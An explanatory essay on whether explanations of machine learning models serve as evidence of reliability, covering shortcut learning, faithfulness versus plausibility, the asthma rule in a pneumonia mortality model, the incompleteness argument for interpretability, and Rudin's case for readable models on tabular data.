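# Transparency as a proxy for reliability in machine learning

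## Reliability, transparency and explanation: the basic terms

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The result, called a model, takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as the chance that the applicant will repay. Banks, hospitals and courts use models whose rules often nobody can read, so people deciding whether to rely on one frequently ask for an explanation of how it reaches its outputs. They use the explanation as a proxy for reliability, which means they check it because they cannot measure reliability directly. Transparency here means whatever lets people understand how a model reaches its outputs, and researchers dispute how well it can stand in for reliability.

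### Training and testing

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers: how many payments each made late, how much of their available credit they were using (their debt ratio), and whether they repaid. A model for predicting repayment starts with arbitrary numerical settings, called parameters. In training, the computer predicts the outcome for each borrower, measures the error against what happened, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A neural network chains many layers of such sums and can have millions of parameters or far more.

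A model with enough parameters could do well on its training records by memorising them. Developers therefore set aside a random portion of the records, the held-out test set, and score the finished model on it. Because the split is random, a high score shows only that the model does well on new cases of the same kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. For a credit-scoring model, a recession would cause such a shift. Applicants can also cause one. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their credit score without making them more likely to repay.

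*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a model that passes a held-out test for the wrong reason. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The held-out pictures followed the same pattern, and the network did very well on them. When the researchers moved the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the stars appeared rather than what they looked like. A rule based on counting white pixels would also have passed the held-out test, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures of the same kind could not have distinguished either rule from the intended one. A rule that predicts the answer in the training data but fails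 elsewhere is called a shortcut.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. A network could identify either hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner.

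Within each hospital, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. So it did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and much of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues then made versions of the training data that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but these results are fairly direct evidence that the network used the hospital signal whenever it helped predict pneumonia.

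### Reliability, accuracy and trust

Reliability means how consistently a model behaves acceptably in the conditions where people use it, including conditions that differ from its tests. Accuracy is only the share of right answers on a particular test. Two AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) could both succeed 80% of the time on the same ten tasks but fail in different ways. Agent A completes eight of the tasks on every attempt and always fails the other two. Agent B succeeds at each task four times in five, and nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail. Users can avoid A's failures by not giving it those two tasks, but they can't avoid B's failures this way.

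Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average across tasks. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also get 1, which is why the definition of reliability needs the word "acceptably". Besides consistency, they measure robustness (whether performance holds up when the wording, tools or surroundings change), predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety (how much harm failures cause). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

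A very accurate model can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. If agents A and B had to succeed four times in a row on each task, A would keep its 80% while B would fall to about 41%, so the drop in the models' scores is a sign of inconsistency, either between repeats or between variants of one question. The lower figure is more useful to someone who means to run the model a thousand times unattended. Averages also don't show how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and Rabanser and colleagues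 keep safety out of their overall score for that reason.

Acceptable behaviour can include more than correct answers. A loan model that forecasts repayment well but discriminates by race is not behaving acceptably, and its test score may not reveal the discrimination. The argument for explanation starts from the difficulty of writing down everything people want from a model.

Trust is an attitude that people have towards a model, and Lipton considers several things the word might mean. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough record of accuracy should be enough to justify it, and an explanation adds nothing. It might instead mean feeling at ease with something familiar. If it means willingness to hand over control, people will care which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, and reliability is a large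 part of it. A loan officer can trust an unreliable model because its explanations are pleasant to read, or distrust a reliable one that offers none.

### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of a model, or of one of its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Researchers disagree on how to define the terms in this area, but most of the evidence concerns four kinds of thing.

One is a readable model, whose rules or terms are few and simple enough for a person to inspect directly. Suppose a bank starts each applicant at 100 points, subtracts 15 for each late payment and 1 for each percent of available credit in use, and lends to anyone with 40 or more. An applicant with two late payments who is using 35% of her credit gets 35 points and is refused. She can redo the sum herself and see that with one fewer late payment she would have had 50 points and the loan. Here the model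 is also the explanation. Lipton's strictest test for this sort of transparency is whether a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a model's size matters more than its type, and he notes that an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Now suppose a neural network with hundreds of inputs refused the same applicant. A separate program can vary the inputs, record how the output changes, and score how much each input contributed, giving perhaps −0.30 for the late payments, −0.12 for the credit in use and +0.05 for the age of her oldest account. This is a feature attribution, a type of post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model without making the model simpler. The applicant learns what counted against her but not the rule, and she cannot work out from the scores whether one fewer late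 payment would have changed the decision.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can explain their answers in prose. If someone asks a chatbot to split an $84 restaurant bill four ways with a 10% tip, it might first write that the tip brings the total to $92.40 and that a quarter of this is $23.10, and then give its answer. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. It looks like a record of the calculation, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

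The last kind is a finding about a network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network computes by studying its internal activity and weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a short account of the experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found internal activity that represented Texas partway through the computation. They replaced it with the activity for California, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorised the answer. However, Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even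 on short prompts, and that a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a person.

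The reasons people give for their own choices can also differ from the actual causes. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, and later work gives that concern some support. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between two pictures, were shown the rejected one as if they had chosen it, and were asked for their reasons. They often gave reasons without objecting, yet their pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not they reported anything, and many had noticed the switch. People may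 therefore give false reasons out of tact as well as ignorance.

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's stated reasoning with the computation behind its answer. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it got 95, it outputs the method taught in school, adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. The answer was right, but the explanation, though sensible, described a different procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned its explanations from text that people wrote but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. Stated reasoning can also be faithful. When the same researchers examined a chain of thought for the square root of 0.64, they found its intermediate step inside the network too.

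Confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous because plausibility is much easier to judge. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misdescribes how the model made the forecast. They call this possibly the worst case. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. People who use an explanation as a proxy for reliability often have to rely on such tests to check the explanation. The tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating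 faithfulness as an open problem.

Neither quality is the same as reliability. A faithful account of the pneumonia network would have pointed to the metal token. Any radiologist would find that absurd, which is why the account would have been valuable. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting does not reflect how the model reached its output, yet users would make better decisions with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error.

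People wanted computer programs to explain their decisions long before today's machine learning models. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones it had applied in a given case. Its explanations were faithful almost by construction, because the listed rules were part of the program itself, and a doctor could dispute any of them on medical grounds. Neural networks have no such rules to list. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks, and in the 2010s public concern about racial and other bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions added to the demand for explanations. An explanation of a neural network may or may not match its computation, yet readers want to use it to draw conclusions about cases that nobody has tested. The question is when a good explanation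 is evidence that a model is reliable.

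## The argument for explanation where safety and fairness cannot be fully specified

Safety and fairness are hard to quantify. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that engineers may be unable to list every test a safe semi-autonomous car must pass, and that a bank may be unable to list every hidden factor that could make its credit scores discriminatory. They describe a "popular fallback" in such cases, interpretability, which they define as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check that reasoning against standards they could not write down in full.

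In this argument, explanation supplements testing. A bank with a good test for discrimination should run it, and use explanation for whatever the test leaves out. People can often recognise a fault they could not have defined. A loan officer may have no definition of unfair lending that covers every case, but she can object when she learns that a model marks applicants down for the school they attended. A test gives direct evidence only about the applicants in it, while an explanation can also cover cases that nobody has tried. If a bank's scoring rule uses only late payments and credit in use, the bank can see that age is not part of the calculation for any current or future applicant.

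Doshi-Velez and Kim include reliability, along with fairness, privacy and robustness, among the properties that interpretability can help people assess "qualitatively". They therefore treat explanation as rough evidence of reliability.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty to explain why collecting more data or running more tests is not enough. When a defence system combines several sensor readings to estimate a missile's position, the estimate is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain and account for it. The same is true of a model trained on few examples or with poor sensors. Incompleteness is a gap between what people want and what the formal objective and tests cover. It can bias the results by an amount nobody can calculate, because the missing item is not part of the calculation.

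A bank with only 200 past loans to learn from faces uncertainty, which another 20,000 would reduce. If it has records only for people it lent to, it also faces incompleteness, because more of these records would not show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) say in their conference tutorial slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that more data or a cleverer algorithm will not help with incompleteness. They add that interpretability "is not safety" but can help expose safety problems.

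Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete, one of which is scientific understanding. A scientist wants knowledge from a model, but nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so the best she can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. The explanation is the intended output here, so this case does not support using explanation as a proxy for reliability.

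Developers can almost never test the safety of a complex system from end to end, because they cannot list every scenario in which it might fail, and they may not be able to flag every bad output either. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the need for explanation varies with the question. An engineer who wants to know which sensor readings make a car drift 10 centimetres off the road has a specific list to check. She needs far more explanation to judge whether the car drives safely in cities, because she has no exhaustive list of scenarios or safety criteria.

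In the ethical case, people's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Even a developer who protects particular groups can miss a bias that nobody anticipated. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Nobody set out to build gender bias into them, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

Objectives can also be mismatched, meaning the model is optimized for a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might select the treatment that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. The last case is a trade-off between well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction. People may not know how much of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case. An explanation might show them what a model gives up, but they would still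 have to choose how to balance the goals.

Lipton had made a similar argument a year earlier. Calculating a test score requires only the model's predictions and the right answers, so if people have the score and still want an explanation, they must care about something the score leaves out. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to find productive staff and to act ethically and legally, but typically cannot optimise it directly for ethics or legality. A police force might have a model that forecasts crime accurately from records that reflect racial bias. If the force responds by sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods, it could perpetuate the pattern in those records. Lipton concludes that people want interpretability when the formal objective, usually performance on a test set, does not match the real consequences of using the model.

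This argument explains the demand for explanations well, but it does not show that explanations meet that demand. An employer worried about the law may receive an explanation that has no bearing on the law. Lipton, discussing European rules on automated decisions, asks how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". He suggests that a useful explanation would have to make falsifiable claims and give the person affected a way to change the decision if those claims were false.

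### The pneumonia case

The standard example of the argument comes from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and usually be more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

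The models did well. Each could rank patients by risk or be set to select a safer or larger group. When set to select roughly the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, seven of the eight models each chose a group in which no more than two had died. A hospital could easily have taken this as grounds for sending such patients home.

One of the methods learned rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. Rich Caruana, who trained the project's neural network, reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) that the rule-learning program also learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance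 of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers asked the project's doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, some straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

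The rule matched the records but was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. The researchers planned to keep patients with low predicted risk out of hospital, and asthmatic patients had a low risk because hospitals treated them so aggressively. A model that followed the pattern could have recommended withdrawing the care that was keeping them alive.

The accuracy score could not reveal this because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same sort of care. The asthma rule was true of them as well, so correcting it would probably have lowered the score. The records showed who died under the treatment they received, but according to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the project needed each patient's risk if everyone received the same quality of care. More records of hospital patients would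 only have confirmed the pattern. Cooper and colleagues note that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would go home. This is incompleteness in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. The tutorial uses the case as its example of a safety problem, but it fits their description of mismatched objectives just as well.

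*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network was the most accurate model the researchers had. On one set of patients, it scored 0.86 for ranking those who died above those who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, its lead was only about 0.02. The researchers still judged it too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the error about asthma, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers decided to go forward only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers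 risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

*risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …*

Each *f* is a curve or chart that a doctor can look at. The total converts to a probability. If one term adds a full point, as a fever above 41.5°C does, a 10% chance of dying rises to about 23%. The model had 56 terms and scored 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 of logistic regression. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had in the 1990s. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed the first time. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care,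 and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed it.

The asthma pattern is solid, because the new model found it again in the same data. The story of the rule's original discovery rests on Caruana's later accounts, since neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues mention the rule. The reason for the pattern is less certain. Caruana remembers the doctors saying "probably" when they explained it, while the 2015 paper states their explanation as fact and gives no admission figures for asthmatic patients. The harm was also only predicted, because the researchers never used the network on patients.

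Nobody explained the neural network itself. The researchers read a rule in one model and inferred that the network, trained on the same data, had learned the same thing. This was reasonable, since the pattern was in the data and the network was good at finding patterns. But their explanation was closer to one of the data than of the network. It was also incomplete, since the rules had revealed the problem with asthma but not the one with chest pain.

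Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think that most accounts misdiagnose the fault. The model had learned to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to use it to estimate how likely the patient was to survive at home. Cooper and colleagues had openly stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had listed the same assumption as a limitation, and both groups planned to check it on data that included patients treated at home. So the researchers knew about the difference from thinking about where their data came from, and the asthma rule added an example of a particular group for whom the assumption was false.

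That is still a considerable benefit. Lasko and colleagues say the case shows the clear value of interpretable models, but they object that Caruana and colleagues proposed to patch the asthma term when they should have questioned the use of the model. They have a point. The explanation exposed a fault but could not supply the correct number. Setting the term to zero makes the model ignore asthma, although the doctors thought asthmatic patients were in more danger than others, and the data still contain nothing about what happens to patients at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a study of tools for editing readable models, removes the effect of asthma in the same way and calls the edit a step in the right direction that needs further experiments.

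Caruana adds that the asthma rule would not be a fault in a model with a different purpose. An insurance company forecasting its costs should use the rule, because asthmatic patients will continue to receive good care and survive. Someone reading an explanation therefore has to know what the model is for before judging whether its reasoning is bad.

### Where the argument does not apply

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think that every model needs an explanation. Systems that choose advertisements, sort mail by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding all work without human intervention, and nobody needs them to explain each output. Doshi-Velez and Kim give two possible reasons: errors may have no serious consequences, or people may have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its flaws. Aircraft collisions have very serious consequences,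 so that example must rest on the second reason. This is a large concession, because it means that a good enough record can justify trust without any explanation, even when lives depend on the system. The tutorial adds that people may not want an explanation when it would help others game the system.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that a formal definition can make explanation unnecessary. Researchers on fairness and privacy defined precise criteria, and rigorous work followed "without the need for interpretability". If a bank decides that fairness means approving equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate, it can measure the two rates. But fairness is also one of their examples of incompleteness. The two positions are consistent if a formal definition covers only part of what people mean by fairness, which seems right. For example, comparing the bank's two rates would not show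 whether its model treats older applicants unfairly.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021), a later survey, lists measured performance as a separate way to hold an AI system to account. Where people can quantify a goal, they can measure whether the system meets it, and monitoring can catch many small errors that a reader of explanations would miss. But the people monitoring a system generally have to decide in advance what to record, so they may not notice that it is serving some unexpected group badly. Explanations can help people find flaws they were not looking for.

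*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) allows a similar exception, accepting that in many applications a model can rely on complicated correlations, provided that they are not misleading as they were in the pneumonia case. But someone has to find out whether the correlations are misleading, and in the pneumonia case the test score did not show that they were.

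### The premises of the argument

To get from incompleteness to the conclusion that a good explanation is evidence of reliability, the argument needs several steps:

1. People want a model to behave acceptably in use, which includes being safe and fair as well as accurate.
2. For some tasks, nobody can write down everything this requires, so a model can pass every available test and still behave unacceptably.
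3. The explanation is faithful to the model.
4. A person who reads the explanation can recognise bad reasoning, even without a complete definition of safety or fairness.
5. Models that reason badly fail in use more often than models that reason well.
6. Therefore, if a competent reader finds nothing wrong with the explanation, the model is more likely to be reliable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for the first two. The next three are hidden premises, and the argument fails without them.

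Like MYCIN's rules, the asthma rule was necessarily faithful, because it was part of the model that the researchers were reading. An explanation of a neural network may not be faithful to the network.

The bad reasoning in this case was easy to recognise because, as Caruana says, nobody needs a background in medicine to question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Other patterns in the newer model were much harder to judge. Its curve for age showed the risk of death jumping at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They could not tell whether the second arose because doctors treated patients over 85 differently or was an artefact of the model. A reader who cannot tell whether a pattern is real may let a fault through, or may reject a true and useful pattern because it looks odd.

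The link between bad reasoning and failure is also less obvious than it sounds. Lasko and colleagues argue that human experts also use clues about how a hospital works, which most people would call cheating if a model used them instead of signs of disease. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and knowing this probably improves her diagnosis. Such clues can fail when a model moves to another hospital, but a model that stays where it was trained may do very well with them.

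Finding a fault in a model takes less evidence than ruling faults out. The researchers needed to see only one bad rule to reject the pneumonia model, but to approve it they would have needed an explanation that showed every pattern that mattered. The rules had left out at least two patterns that looked suspicious. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one way to make the effects of a gap visible, which fits the more modest use of finding faults. People who use an explanation as a proxy for reliability usually want to rule faults out, since they hope to trust the model after seeing a good explanation.

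### What a proxy has to do

A smoke alarm that sounded all day would tell nobody whether there was a fire. An explanation has the same problem if reliable and unreliable models produce equally plausible ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Write *R* for "the model is reliable", *U* for "the model is unreliable" and *E* for "the explanation is plausible". Then

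*P(R given E) = P(E given R) × P(R) / [P(E given R) × P(R) + P(E given U) × P(U)]*

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of models are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 60% of the unreliable ones give a plausible explanation. Out of 1,000 models, 720 of the 800 reliable ones and 120 of the 200 unreliable ones would give one. So 720 of the 840 models with plausible explanations, or about 86%, would be reliable. Reading a plausible explanation would therefore raise a buyer's confidence in a model from 80% to about 86%. If only 10% of unreliable models gave one, there would be 20 of them instead of 120, and the buyer's confidence would rise to about 97%.

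| Unreliable models that give a plausible explanation | Confidence after a plausible explanation | Confidence after an implausible one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |

The top row shows a useless proxy, which leaves confidence unchanged. In the middle row, a plausible explanation adds little confidence, but an implausible one cuts it from 80% to 50%. A mediocre proxy can therefore be useful as a warning even though it is a poor reason for approval. This depends on the starting point, because confidence that is already fairly high has more room to fall than to rise.

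The hidden premises all affect the percentage in the first column. If explanations are often unfaithful, a model with a dangerous rule can have a sensible explanation. If readers cannot recognise bad reasoning, they will find even a faithful explanation of that rule plausible. If bad reasoning has little to do with failure, unreliable models will look as good as reliable ones, however carefully people read the explanations. Developers can also unintentionally raise the percentage by trying different explanation methods until the result looks right.

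The figure should also be measured on models that have already passed their tests, because those are the models people are considering using. An explanation adds nothing if it exposes only faults that a test would have caught. To estimate the figure, researchers need to take models with known faults that ordinary tests miss, show readers the explanations, and count how many of the models the readers approve.

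## The argument for using only models simple enough to read

The researchers in the pneumonia case set aside their most accurate model because they could not tell what it had learned. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should make this normal practice by using readable models instead of building complex ones and explaining them afterwards. She agrees that people need to see how a model reaches its predictions, but she doesn't think a post hoc explanation can show them.

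Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Large neural networks are usually too complicated to follow. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

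### Why Rudin rejects post hoc explanations

Suppose a bank builds a simple model to explain a complex one. If the simple model did the same calculation for every applicant, the bank could use it and discard the complex one. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the model.

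An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model's dependence on race could have come from nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that it couldn't represent.

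Rudin also has practical complaints about COMPAS. It needs more than 130 entries per defendant, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, against 3% for a model with three entries. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out. With a readable model, they could see which factors were included.

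A simpler explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, but it can still be useful, just as a medical test that is right 90% of the time is still evidence. Rudin herself says that even an explained black box would have exposed the fault in a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The loss of accuracy can also be small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations of a black box into predictors and found that they predicted nearly as well as the black box. Rudin's case is therefore much stronger if a readable model can be just as accurate as the black box, because then nobody has a reason to accept even a small error in the explanation.

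### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

Rudin gives an example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

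A man of 22 with one prior offence passes the first three rules, so the list predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had similar error rates to COMPAS. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

The setting λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most lists without checking them. It finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

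A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin's example, from an algorithm called RiskSLIM, estimates the chance of arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, another for an arrest under a local ordinance and another for being 18 to 24. Being 40 or over takes a point away. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 a 73.1% risk and 3 an 88.1% risk. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 1. A judge can see roughly how much each item counts and so can adjust the estimate for something she knows that the form leaves out.

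The newer pneumonia model was a generalised additive model with some extra terms for pairs of inputs. The basic form, with a baseline *b* and a curve *f* for each input *x*, is

*score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)*

A linear model has to represent the relationship between each input and the prediction as a straight line. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot show.

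Suppose a bank's model of default has a baseline score of −1.5. Its curve for late payments adds 0.2 for one, 0.9 for two and 1.1 for three, and its curve for credit in use subtracts 0.2 at 35%. An applicant with two late payments who uses 35% of her credit scores −1.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.8, which the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−score) converts to a 31% chance of default. With one late payment her chance would be 18%, and with three it would be 35%. The bank can see that the second late payment matters much more than the third, and can ask whether that makes sense.

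### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four accounts of one murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. If the best model has an error rate of 27% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type with an error rate of 28% or less.

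These models can differ greatly in how much they rely on a given input. Rudin and colleagues trained several on the same loan data and then scrambled one input, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk. The prediction error of boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, rose by 18%. The error of an additive model rose by only 1%, so that model had barely used the input.

If the Rashomon set is large, some of its members are probably simple. Suppose every point in a country is within 10 km of a petrol station. A region with room for four separate circles of 10 km radius must then contain at least four petrol stations, one in each circle. Here the region is the Rashomon set, the petrol stations are the simple models, and the distance between two models is how much they differ as functions. The argument works only if every complex model has a simple one nearby. Rudin and colleagues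 think this is reasonable for decision trees, since a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one.

They trace large Rashomon sets partly to noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes, for example because one borrower loses her job and another doesn't. A complex model tends to fit such accidents in the training records and then do badly on new cases, so the analyst switches to a simpler type of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform nearly as well as the best.

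This also explains why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so a simple copy loses accuracy wherever it misses a curve in those outputs, even one that came from fitting noise. A simple model of the real outcomes can leave such a curve out. Under the theory, an accurate readable model is likely but not guaranteed to exist, and finding one can be hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

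### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin's main example comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven methods on the same 23 inputs, using the same ranking score that Zech and colleagues used for the X-ray network.

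| Model | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The results varied by about two percentage points between test portions, so the order of the top four means little. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%. On these data, the bank would gain nothing from a neural network.

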